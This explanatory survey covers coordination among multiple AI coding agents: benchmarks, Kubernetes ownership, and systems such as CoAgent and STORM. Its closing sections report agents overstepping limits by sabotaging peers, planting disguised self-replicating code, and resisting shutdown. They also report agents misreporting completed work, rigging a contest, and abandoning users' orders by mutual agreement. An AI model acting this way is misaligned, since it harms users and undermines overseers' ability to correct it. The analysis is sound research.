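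The finished games were all bad, so we can't use them to judge which model coordinated best. They ran at the wrong speed for people, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, which good coordination would not have fixed.

In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at once, and 18 of them created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. Agents collide so often because similar agents with similar information tend to make the same choice, and two of them may well pick the same task from a list. A team of people would probably spread out more by chance, so with agents it matters more that only one can claim each task.

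### Two agents whose features collide

Unlike the game experiment, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has right answers to score against. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents must each add one new feature to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own container, but the two can message each other at any time.

The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to prove that the features are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict if nobody coordinates them. When both agents finish, the researchers merge the changes, using a small model to fix trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and run the tests for both features on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent also attempts both features.

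Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent alone. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature had an 83% chance of working, two would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The four-agent result is well below 47%, which suggests that coordination also got worse.

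Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate for any model. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. These are correlations, and agents that plan early may do better for other reasons, but the benefit of an early plan appeared at seven of eight levels of difficulty.

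Avoiding a merge conflict was often not enough to make the code work. In one run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so their changes merged but the tests failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% | Both agents described their edits to a file, but one wrote its code as if the other's would not exist |
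| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it complete, but it was missing from the merged code |
| The agents failed to exchange necessary information | 26% | One asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer |

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section to the partner's branch would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead. An agent in the partner's position needs to change its plan after reading such a warning, and a more detailed warning might not have helped.

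The agents could not see each other's code, so when one reported a change, its partner had to either trust the report or ignore it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should back up such reports with something the partner can check, such as the exact text of the change.

### Results for a newer model

CooperBench (2026), a May report on the project's website, gives results for pairs of GPT-5.5 agents. Some pairs shared a Git repository, and others worked as a team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad (a folder both agents can read and write). If both agents try to claim the same task, the task list lets only one succeed. The researchers also removed parts of the team set-up one at a time on a subset of 50 tasks. The figures for the subset's first three rows come from ProKil (2026), in *docs*, notes that accompany the benchmark's code.

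| Set-up | All tasks | 50-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 24 of 50 |
| Pair with messages only | not tested | 13 of 50 |
| Pair with shared Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 28 of 50 |
| Team with task list and scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) | 31 of 50 |
| Team without the task list | not tested | 20 of 48 |
| Team without the scratchpad | not tested | 15 of 46 |

With messages alone, pairs running the newer model still succeeded about half as often as one agent. Giving the agents access to each other's code closed most of the gap, and the full team did slightly better than one agent. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so current models may do better in every set-up.

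Small differences on the 50-task subset mean little. In a second set of figures for the same tasks, the single agent passed 27 and the pair with shared Git passed 25, which reverses their order in the first set. The drop from 31 to 15 without the scratchpad is too large to be explained by this variation, but this is less certain for the drop to 20 without the task list.

The lead mainly helped by combining the two features. The agents' changes conflicted in 79% of the team's tasks, and the lead usually resolved this by adding its partner's work to its own and rerunning the tests. This took a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds after the partner finished. Cursor found that a similar role slowed its project down, but its agent had to serve hundreds of workers instead of one. In 87% of the CooperBench teams' failures, the combined code didn't run at all, so a mistake by the lead could waste both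 agents' work.

Anthropic recommends a single Claude Code session over a team for work with many dependencies or edits to the same file. That advice fits these results, since a team of two gained only about five percentage points over one agent on overlapping tasks.

### What an owner should leave behind

In these teams, an agent that finds an unfinished task has to rely on whatever the task's owner wrote down before it stopped. The table uses the half-finished database migration from the opening example to show what a useful note could contain.

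| What the owner records | In the migration | What the finder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is doing the work | The agent's name, machine and process number | Check whether the owner is running and send it a message |
| For whom | The database team, and the request it made | Ask someone with authority before undoing or finishing the work |
| What is done | The six converted tables, with a query that confirms each one | Avoid repeating a step, after checking the tables |
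| What remains | The other four tables, and anything that must wait until they are converted | Judge whether finishing requires any new decisions |
| When the claim expires | A time, such as 14:30, that the owner extends while it works | Know how long to wait before investigating |

The evidence for notes is strongest for those that record what is done and what remains. The scratchpad result supports sharing this information, but the agents also used the scratchpad to exchange code, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the notes. The takeover experiment in the opening section tested notes more directly and found that models rarely repeated a recorded update, but it didn't involve two agents working at once.

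Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes a team of agents at the database company Cockroach Labs that processed over a million lines of code with only seven reverts. Storm and Shamim credit careful records, strict tests and reviews of each plan. They had no comparison group, so the tests and reviews may have mattered more than the records.

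None of these experiments tests whether it helps to record the principal or an expiry time. The argument for recording the principal is that somebody has to respond when a finder escalates. It is obvious who that is in a team with one principal, but it may not be when agents work for different people.

An expiry time works like the leases described earlier and also gives waiting agents less reason to keep checking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed for places in a limited job queue and wrote programs that requested one 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Software should set and renew the expiry time where possible, because Carlini found that Claude can't tell how much time has passed and may spend hours running tests.

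An owner that crashes can't write a note afterwards, so it has to update the note as it works. Even an up-to-date note may be wrong. In an early CooperBench trial that ProKil describes, the two agents marked all five tasks as done, and one left its code and a summary in the scratchpad. Both then submitted empty files and scored zero because they never put the code where the test checked. Another agent relying on the task list would have concluded that no work remained.

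According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, critical details often disappear after several handoffs, when one agent summarises another's findings for a third. A task's owner can reduce this loss by pointing to the original files and test results in its notes, so that an agent that later finds the work doesn't have to rely on summaries.

Keeping records up to date also takes time. CooperBench's teams also had a formal system for requests and replies, and removing it made no clear difference to their success rate, which was 61% with the system and 62% without it. Without the system, the lead worked for 14 seconds less after its partner had finished, because it spent fewer turns getting its partner to mark tasks as done.

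## Two agents changing one Kubernetes cluster

Claims keep agents off each other's tasks, but they don't help when one task depends on something another is changing, even though the two look separate. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a failure on a Kubernetes cluster and built a system called CoAgent to prevent it. Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Users describe what should be running, such as three copies of a web server, and Kubernetes starts and stops programs until the cluster matches the description.

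### How Kubernetes records who manages a field

Kubernetes stores each description as an object with fields, such as the number of copies to run. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, every object also contains a record of who manages which fields. Each entry gives the manager's name, the time and the kind of operation.

With server-side apply, a client sends only the fields it has an opinion on. If the request would change a field that another manager also claims, Kubernetes rejects it. Suppose an agent wants a web server to run three copies, but another manager has set the number to five. The agent can respond in one of these ways:

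| Option | What the agent sends | Copies | Who manages the number afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The same request, with a setting that forces it through | 3 | The agent |
| Give up the field | A request that leaves out the number | 5 | The other manager |
| Share the field | A request with the number changed to 5 | 5 | Both |

If both manage the number, either one gets a conflict the next time it tries to change it. A client can also share a field and still add something of its own. In an example from Strimzi (2026), a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, a client's request repeats the value of a label-like note that Strimzi's program manages and adds a second note.

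Tools choose different options by default. Kubernetes (2022) describes a deployment tool called Kluctl that won't overwrite a field it has lost to another manager unless the user tells it to. But Kubernetes recommends that controllers, programs that continuously adjust the cluster, always force their changes on objects they own, because they may have no way to resolve a conflict. Two controllers that both treated the same object as their own could then overwrite each other indefinitely, as some Wikipedia bots did.

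Giving up a field before anyone else has taken it over can also do harm. Suppose a user has set a web server to three copies and then switches on an autoscaler, which adjusts the number to match demand. If the user removes the number from their description before the autoscaler first changes it, Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The user can avoid this by leaving the number in place until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has taken over.

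The record has gaps. Kubernetes checks for conflicts only when a client uses server-side apply. An ordinary update always goes through and takes over the field. Kubernetes' standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, also uses "kubectl" as its default manager name, whoever runs it, so two agents using it look like one manager and get no conflict when they change each other's fields. If the second agent applies a description that leaves out a field the first had applied, Kubernetes deletes the field or resets it to its default. Each agent needs its own manager name for the record to distinguish their changes.

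Even when the agents use separate names, the record shows only who sets a field. It doesn't show which agents have read the field and are relying on its value.

### A repair and a copy that crossed

In the failure that Lyu and colleagues recorded, one agent had to repair a cluster after a faulty update. The update had left three services, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`, running a bad image (an image is a packaged program ready to run). The agent had to find every affected service and restore the right image.

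Another agent was preparing a canary for `geo`. A canary is a separate deployment that takes a small share of live traffic, so that a faulty release affects few users. This agent had to look up which image `geo` was running and create a deployment called `geo-canary` with the same image. The canary would run no copies until the next release.

| Time | What happened | Image of `geo` | Image of `geo-canary` |
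|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image | Bad | Doesn't exist yet |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads the image of `geo` | Bad | Doesn't exist yet |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates `geo-canary` with the image it read | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success. The canary caused no alarm because it wasn't running, but at the next release it would have sent live traffic to an image known to be bad.

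This could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If the repair had come first, the canary agent would have copied the good image. If the canary had come first, the repair agent would have found four deployments with the bad image and fixed them all. A run is serializable if what each agent sees and what the agents leave behind both match the result of running them one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues want every run of several agents to be serializable.

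Neither order fits what both agents saw. The canary agent read the image before the repair, so it would have to come first. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed, so it would have to come first too. These requirements form a loop, like transactions waiting on each other in a deadlock, except that neither agent stops or gets an error.

Common ways of separating agents would not have helped. The repair agent changed only existing deployments and the canary agent only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object and Kubernetes' record of field managers would show no conflict. Git worktrees give each agent a separate copy of the files, but that isn't possible with a live cluster. A merge check for overlapping edits would also have found none.

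Lyu and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every read was correct when the agent made it. The repair agent's closing check listed the other agent's new canary, but the repair agent decided that it was outside the incident it had to fix. Leaving the canary alone was reasonable, since the repair agent had no instructions about canaries, but it could have looked at the canary's image and mentioned it in its final report.

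### Why locks and restarts suit agents badly

Databases usually achieve serializability with locks or with a check at the end of each transaction. Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and holds them until it commits. Under optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor used for its shared file, a transaction runs without locks and starts again if anything it read has changed by the end.

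Agents read far more than they need. They search whole code repositories and list everything on a cluster, so they take many locks or have many reads that can go stale. They also hold locks while they reason, and they lose minutes of work when they restart.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with both methods. The agents took 50.2 seconds when they worked one after the other. With no coordination, they took 31.8 seconds but produced the wrong result. With locks, each agent held shared locks on things the other needed to change, and they deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system aborted the canary agent and reversed its work. When that agent restarted, its first read had to wait until the repair agent had finished. The run took 53.1 seconds, 2.9 seconds longer than when the agents worked one after the other.

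With the check at the end, the run took 63.7 seconds. The canary agent had first examined the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs made something it had read out of date. It discarded about 32 seconds of work and started over, although only the canary's image was wrong.

Both methods also assume that the system can keep unfinished changes apart from the live data or roll them back, and a cluster can do neither. An agent debugging a service has to change the live cluster to see what happens, and a change that has already affected running programs can't simply be erased. To test the two methods, the researchers had to give them CoAgent's tools for undoing changes.

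### Ranks and one-way notices

CoAgent is software that sits between the agents and their tools, so every tool call passes through it. When something an agent relied on has changed, CoAgent notifies that agent, which then repairs the affected steps. CoAgent does not block or restart agents that conflict.

1. **Ranks.** CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The final result has to match running the agents one at a time in that order, with rank 1 first.
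2. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees changes by agents with lower ranks and its own changes, but none by agents with higher ranks. If the agent with rank 2 has already changed a file, the agent with rank 1 still gets the old version.
3. **Immediate writes.** Changes take effect on the live system straight away. If a lower-ranked agent makes its change late, CoAgent rearranges the changes into rank order.
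4. **Notices.** When an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only what depended on the old value. An agent that had already finished starts again if it receives a notice.

CoAgent rearranges late changes differently depending on their type. Suppose a number starts at 10, the agent with rank 2 adds 5, and the agent with rank 1 then doubles it. Doubling 15 would give 30, but the right answer in rank order is 25. CoAgent therefore undoes the addition, lets the rank 1 agent double 10 to 20, and then reruns the addition. If the rank 2 agent had instead set the number to 500, the doubling would not affect the final value, so CoAgent would record the doubling without applying it.

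Filtered reads also require CoAgent to keep old versions of files and, after each change, save the output of commands such as the one that lists running containers. It can't copy a whole database after every change, so to answer a lower-ranked agent's query, it undoes the higher-ranked agents' changes on the live database, runs the query and notifies the agents whose changes it undid. Anyone else using the database at that moment would presumably see those changes disappear.

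In the canary case, the canary agent had the higher rank. When the repair agent fixed `geo`, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which read the image again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with one command. The correction was done 6.4 seconds after the repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second more than with no coordination.

The reverse ranking should also have worked. The canary agent would have copied the bad image, and CoAgent would have notified the repair agent that the list of deployments it had read now included a new one. The repair agent could then have fixed four deployments instead of three.

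### Why mutual notices never settle

Notifying every agent of every change that affects it might keep the agents from ever finishing, though it may seem simpler. Lyu and colleagues show this with a small example. One agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x, so each agent's change requires the other to act again. If both numbers start at 16, whichever agent goes first sets its number to 8, and the other then sets its own to 4.

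Now suppose they work at the same time and receive notices of each other's changes.

| Round | What each agent has just learned | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other number is 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | The other number is now 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | The other number is now 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | The other number is now 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each agent's correction makes the other's answer wrong, so they keep halving. Both respond sensibly to every notice, and better judgement would not help them.

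With ranks, the exchange ends after one correction. Say the x agent has rank 1. It sets x to 8 and gets no notice about y. The y agent has also set y to 8, based on the old value of x. It receives a notice that x is now 8, changes y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as if the x agent had gone first.

This works for any number of agents. The agent with rank 1 never receives a notice, so it finishes undisturbed. Then nothing can disturb the agent with rank 2, and so on up the ranks. Wound-wait also uses a fixed priority order, but it makes the younger transaction restart, whereas CoAgent requests a correction from the agent with the higher rank number.

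### Undo prepared in advance

CoAgent can rearrange changes only if it can undo them. Its approach comes from the sagas of Garcia-Molina and Salem, in which each short step of a long job has its own compensating transaction. If the job stops after step 3, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. If the system has saved the job's progress, it can instead continue from the last saved point. This suits a job that can always be finished, such as adding interest to every account at a bank.

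Garcia-Molina and Salem warn that compensation can't simply put back the old value. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. To cancel the saga's booking, the system has to subtract one, leaving 42. Restoring the original 40 would erase the other two customers' bookings.

The compensation can also fail, for example because of a bug, leaving the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the code ready, or asking a programmer to fix the problem. They admit that this isn't elegant, but a saga holds no locks while it waits, so the delay hardly affects anyone else.

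CoAgent requires every tool that changes something to have three parts: one that saves whatever an undo would need just before the change, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves a full copy of its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. If the agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's database had used a tool like this, the system would have had a recent copy. But CoAgent deletes its copies once an agent commits, so they don't protect against a mistake noticed the next day.

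Many of CoAgent's reverse parts do restore the old value. For example, the tool reverses a new description of a deployment by applying the previous one. This avoids the problem with the flight bookings because CoAgent first undoes any changes that higher-ranked agents have made since. But it can only undo changes made through its own tools. Suppose an autoscaler raises a web server from three copies to eight while an agent is changing the server's image. If CoAgent then restores the old description and that includes the number of copies, the server goes back to three at a busy time.

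Some actions cannot be undone, and Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They think one can compensate for a letter by sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a cheque by stopping payment. CoAgent is stricter and treats external emails and payments as impossible to undo. It refuses such an action until every lower-ranked agent has committed. By then, no earlier change can invalidate the reason for the action, and the agent receives a notice that it may go ahead.

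A customer's refund could therefore wait for an unrelated, lower-ranked repair. If the repair agent hung, the refund might wait until somebody stepped in.

Agents normally do much of their work by running shell commands. CoAgent can't allow this because it can't determine in advance what a command will read or change. Instead, a separate agent called the ToolSmith builds tools on request. The ToolSmith can read anything on the system but can't change anything. A working agent sends it either a description of the tool it needs or the command it wants to run. The ToolSmith returns a tool that declares what it reads and writes and, if possible, includes a way to undo its changes.

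### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office and five from AIOpsLab, a collection of faults on live Kubernetes clusters. They designed a conflicting task for each one. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. A run counted as correct if its result matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

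| Method | Correct results | Speed compared with taking turns | Token cost compared with taking turns | Conflicts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | The standard for comparison | 1 | 1 | None |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 times | About the same | Undetected |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04 times | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic concurrency control | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts |
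| CoAgent | About 5% below taking turns | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | No deadlocks, by design |

On the worst pair of tasks, optimistic concurrency control used 2.33 times as many tokens as taking turns. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge for them.

CoAgent failed in 5 of its 100 runs, each time because an agent misjudged how a notice affected its task. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a longer project would give it more chances to make them. If each conflict carried an independent 5% risk of a mistake, a project with 20 conflicts would have a 64% chance of at least one.

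The researchers deliberately chose pairs that conflict. In ordinary work, many agents never touch anything the others rely on, so locks and restarts would add less overhead, and running without coordination would go wrong less often. The tests also involved only two agents at a time. They show that CoAgent handles conflicts with less overhead than the older methods, but they don't measure how often a team of agents would need it.

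In a separate test of the ToolSmith, an agent with its tools solved 63 of 71 AIOpsLab tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary shell, and took 20% less time. The ToolSmith built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and it found a way to reverse all 12. Lyu and colleagues think the tools helped by reminding the agent what to check. For example, a tool that listed ports prompted it to compare them. The test supports giving agents well-chosen tools, but it isn't evidence about agents that work at the same time.

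### Where the proof's assumptions could fail

Lyu and colleagues prove that once every agent has finished and no notices are outstanding, CoAgent's result matches running the agents in rank order. In the proof, one agent can depend on another only by reading what the other wrote, overwriting it, or changing something the other had already read. CoAgent's rules make every dependency run from a lower rank to a higher one, so the dependencies can't form a loop like the one in the canary case.

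The proof doesn't cover the time before everything has settled. In the replay, the canary had the bad image for a few seconds. This did no harm because the canary wasn't running, but a canary with live traffic would have sent users to the bad image until the agent corrected it.

The proof also assumes that an agent working alone would succeed, which even good models don't always do. It assumes too that a notified agent repairs exactly the steps that the change affects, but this was wrong in the 5 failed test runs.

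CoAgent assumes that every action on the shared system goes through its tools, which is probably the hardest of its assumptions to meet outside an experiment. An engineer who fixes something by hand doesn't use them, and neither does another company's agent. Kubernetes' own controllers also react to changes, so one command can have effects far beyond the object it names. The tools have to declare these effects correctly, and a model writes the declarations. CoAgent also can't send notices about reads that bypass its tools, and Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement by the S-Bus project in which 74% of agents' reads on a coding workload bypassed the interface meant to track them.

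### Refusing outdated writes and merging edits

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for coding agents. STORM avoids the need for undo by checking for changed files before each write. All the agents share one folder, and every file has a version number. STORM rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed, even if the target file has not. This is stricter than Cursor's version check, which covered only one file.

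When STORM refuses a write, it returns the file's current contents, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other outdated files. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Yang and colleagues note that explaining a conflict lets an agent adapt, while just telling it to retry is simpler and demands less of the model.

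STORM's agents also write a comment above each block of code giving their name and the block's purpose. Other agents have to keep the block and its comment unless their own task requires a change. An agent that finds unfamiliar code can therefore see who wrote it and why, which Git would not show for uncommitted work.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects from which the benchmark's creators had removed most of the working code. The agents had to write the missing code. The table gives the average share of each project's tests that passed.

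| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Team in separate worktrees | 63.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Team with STORM | 82.5% | 70.5% | 63.2% |

STORM clearly beat separate worktrees with all three models, but it did slightly worse than a single agent with two of them. It did better on large projects, so it passed the most tests in total with every model. With Claude, each percentage point of tests passed cost about twice as much as with a single agent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of the comments.

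STORM would probably have missed the canary failure if the deployments had been files. When the canary agent wrote its file at 6.1 seconds, nothing it had read had changed. The repair agent's files were also up to date at 8.2 seconds, because a new file doesn't change the version of any existing one. STORM would therefore have accepted both writes. The canary agent's information went out of date only after its write, and it would have found out only if it had tried to write again. CoAgent covers this case because it records what an agent has read and can reopen that agent's task.

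*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a system of the same name that never rejects a write. It merges simultaneous edits automatically, character by character, using a CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type). No agent's text is lost, but the merged text may not make sense. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function in the same place, both versions remain and the program may not compile.

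Cho and Lee therefore add tools with which agents can claim files, send messages and see what the others are doing. They compared several set-ups on a task to build a financial ledger, with a model scoring the quality of the code from 0 to 1. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent averaged 0.544. Two agents that only shared the merged folder averaged 0.575, and two with the full set of tools averaged 0.669. Two that worked separately and combined their files at the end averaged 0.456, because one agent's version of a file often replaced the other's. The groups had between 11 and 32 runs, so the small gain from merging alone could be chance, but the full system's lead over separate work is more reliable.

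Automatic merging would not have helped with the canary, because both agents' changes had already survived and the problem was that they were incompatible.

### When the tasks themselves are incompatible

CoAgent's proof also requires that the tasks can be done in any order, with each one leaving the next agent a suitable starting point. If one agent has to test a service and another has to delete it, the test has to come first. Lyu and colleagues class this as a mistake in the instructions, which CoAgent isn't meant to fix.

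CoAgent can also let incompatible instructions through unnoticed. Suppose the agent with rank 1 has to turn a setting on and the agent with rank 2 has to turn it off. Running the agents in rank order leaves the setting off, so CoAgent counts that as the correct result and doesn't notify the agent with rank 1. If that agent checks its work before it finishes, the filtered read hides the other agent's change and shows the setting as on. The agent then reports success to its principal, who will find the setting off.

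Kubernetes' simpler record of field managers would work better here, even though it missed the canary. If both agents used server-side apply under their own names, the second to apply would get a conflict naming the first. The second agent could still force its change through, but it would have a reason to stop and ask.

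## Agents with contradictory orders on one server

Kubernetes can warn an agent that somebody else manages the field it wants to change, but most servers give no such warning. Anthropic tested what agents do without one in its August 2026 study of groups of agents. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each in Claude Code on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a Python backend, which each agent had to migrate to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and each model did 120 runs. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use.

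At most one of the three could succeed. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others', and the sabotage became more aggressive as the run went on. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly stopped the others' processes, and planted harmful code, some of it self-replicating, that appeared to come from another agent.

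### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent took away the others' access to the server.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the agents were still in conflict when the four hours ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

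The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The truce might not reassure a user whose agent had been locked out for an hour. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, and that they can use force sooner. The runs covered only one situation, with three copies of the same Claude model, so the results may not hold for newer models or for agents from different companies.

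The outcomes don't show whether the right version won. When the agents use force, the backend ends up in the language of the agent that locked the others out, and when they are passive, it ends up in the language of the most persistent agent. The bourgeois strategy, in which whoever came first keeps the territory, would not have helped, because the agents had no agreed way to tell who was first.

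### From a changed program to an enemy

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and finds a TypeScript version in its place ten minutes later. An agent with orders to use TypeScript would make this replacement even if it didn't know the Rust agent existed. An intruder might also make it, so the Rust agent can't tell from the replacement alone which of them was responsible.

Suppose that on a company's server, a colleague with different orders is 20 times as likely as an intruder. If either of them would have replaced the program, that ratio doesn't change when the Rust agent finds the replacement, so the chance of an intruder is about 5%. The figure of 20 is invented, but any other starting ratio would also stay the same. Here the details also favour the colleague, because an intruder has little reason to rewrite a working backend in TypeScript.

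Retaliation then gives each agent evidence of an attack that it didn't have before. If the Rust agent starts a program that keeps stopping the TypeScript version, the TypeScript agent has better grounds to suspect an attack, because a colleague would be much less likely than an attacker to do that. If the TypeScript agent responds in kind, its behaviour seems to confirm the Rust agent's first suspicion, even though the Rust agent provoked it.

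All three agents made the same mistake, even though they were copies of one model, which should have made it easier to avoid. Each could have asked what it would do if ordered to use TypeScript, and the answer would have matched what it was seeing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

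An agent can't completely rule out an intruder, but it can take steps that make sense whether the other party is an intruder or a colleague. It can save a copy of its work, stop installing new versions, check the server's accounts and logs, and tell its user what it found. Locking the other party out helps only against an intruder, and does harm if it's a colleague.

Suspecting another agent can be an honest mistake, but some of what followed can't be explained that way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which covers processing that could affect a model's output and that a reasonable person, knowing all the facts, would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or against the model's constitution. Thezvi reads this as excluding honest mistakes. An agent that disguises harmful code as another agent's work isn't making an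 honest mistake, because it knows who wrote the code.

### What agents did to stop fighting

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They explained this in commit messages or text files, apologised and agreed on a truce. They then removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

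Removing a program that repeatedly stops other processes matters because the program will keep running after the agent that started it has changed its mind. If one agent agrees to a truce but forgets to remove its program, the other agents will probably conclude that it broke the agreement.

An agent can probably help most here by explaining its own orders, which are in its private context where the others can't look them up. But groups of agents often fail to use what only one member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four had favoured the worse option, but the facts that only one agent had, taken together, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, over 400 runs per model. A single agent with all the facts was right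 nearly every time. Three contradictory orders are much simpler to share, but each agent still has to realise that the others don't know its orders.

A truce usually leaves the migration unfinished. That can still be a good result, because the users can choose a language while the application keeps running. A test that counted only completed migrations would score a successful lockout above a truce.

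### Mythos 5 agents that shared an environment by mistake

Agents have also attacked each other without contradictory orders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one case, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Anthropic unintentionally put several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems in one environment, where they shared files, tools and a limit on calls to outside services. The agents shut down others that used the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic did not explain how the agents did this, but it considered the behaviour consistent with agents taking destructive steps to complete tasks that people had given them.

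The agents were working on separate mathematics problems, so they were competing only for resources. A larger allowance or separate environments would probably have removed the reason to fight. The same model reached a truce in 98% of the runs on the shared server. The mathematics incident is a single case with no published failure rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 120 runs, but it suggests that the model may not reach truces in other situations.

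### When agents hold a contest

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed the codebase over and abandoned their users' instructions.

The Rust agent expected Rust to win the contest, and it looked for measures that would seem fair to the other agents but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay about the experiments, sums up the result in its title.

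The losing agents arguably acted reasonably. The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever happened. A contest takes much less time than hours of sabotage and is less likely to break the application. Performance is also a better reason to choose a language than which agent locked the others out first. The users presumably care about more than the language. If the Go agent's user had known that the alternative was to attack two colleagues' agents, they might well have told it to give way.

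But this last argument only shows that the agent should stop fighting, not that it may hand over the codebase. Its user might have chosen TypeScript because the company's programmers know it, in which case a performance test is irrelevant. None of the agents had the authority to decide which measure counts. An agent also can't cancel an order it didn't give, and three agents that agree have no more authority over their users' orders than one does.

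An agreement can also make the agents harder to correct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept human correction, as an example of a safety property that a group may lack even when each member has it. Each of the three agents might have changed course if its user had asked. Once they have all promised to accept the result of a contest, an agent whose user objects has to either break its promise or disobey its user.

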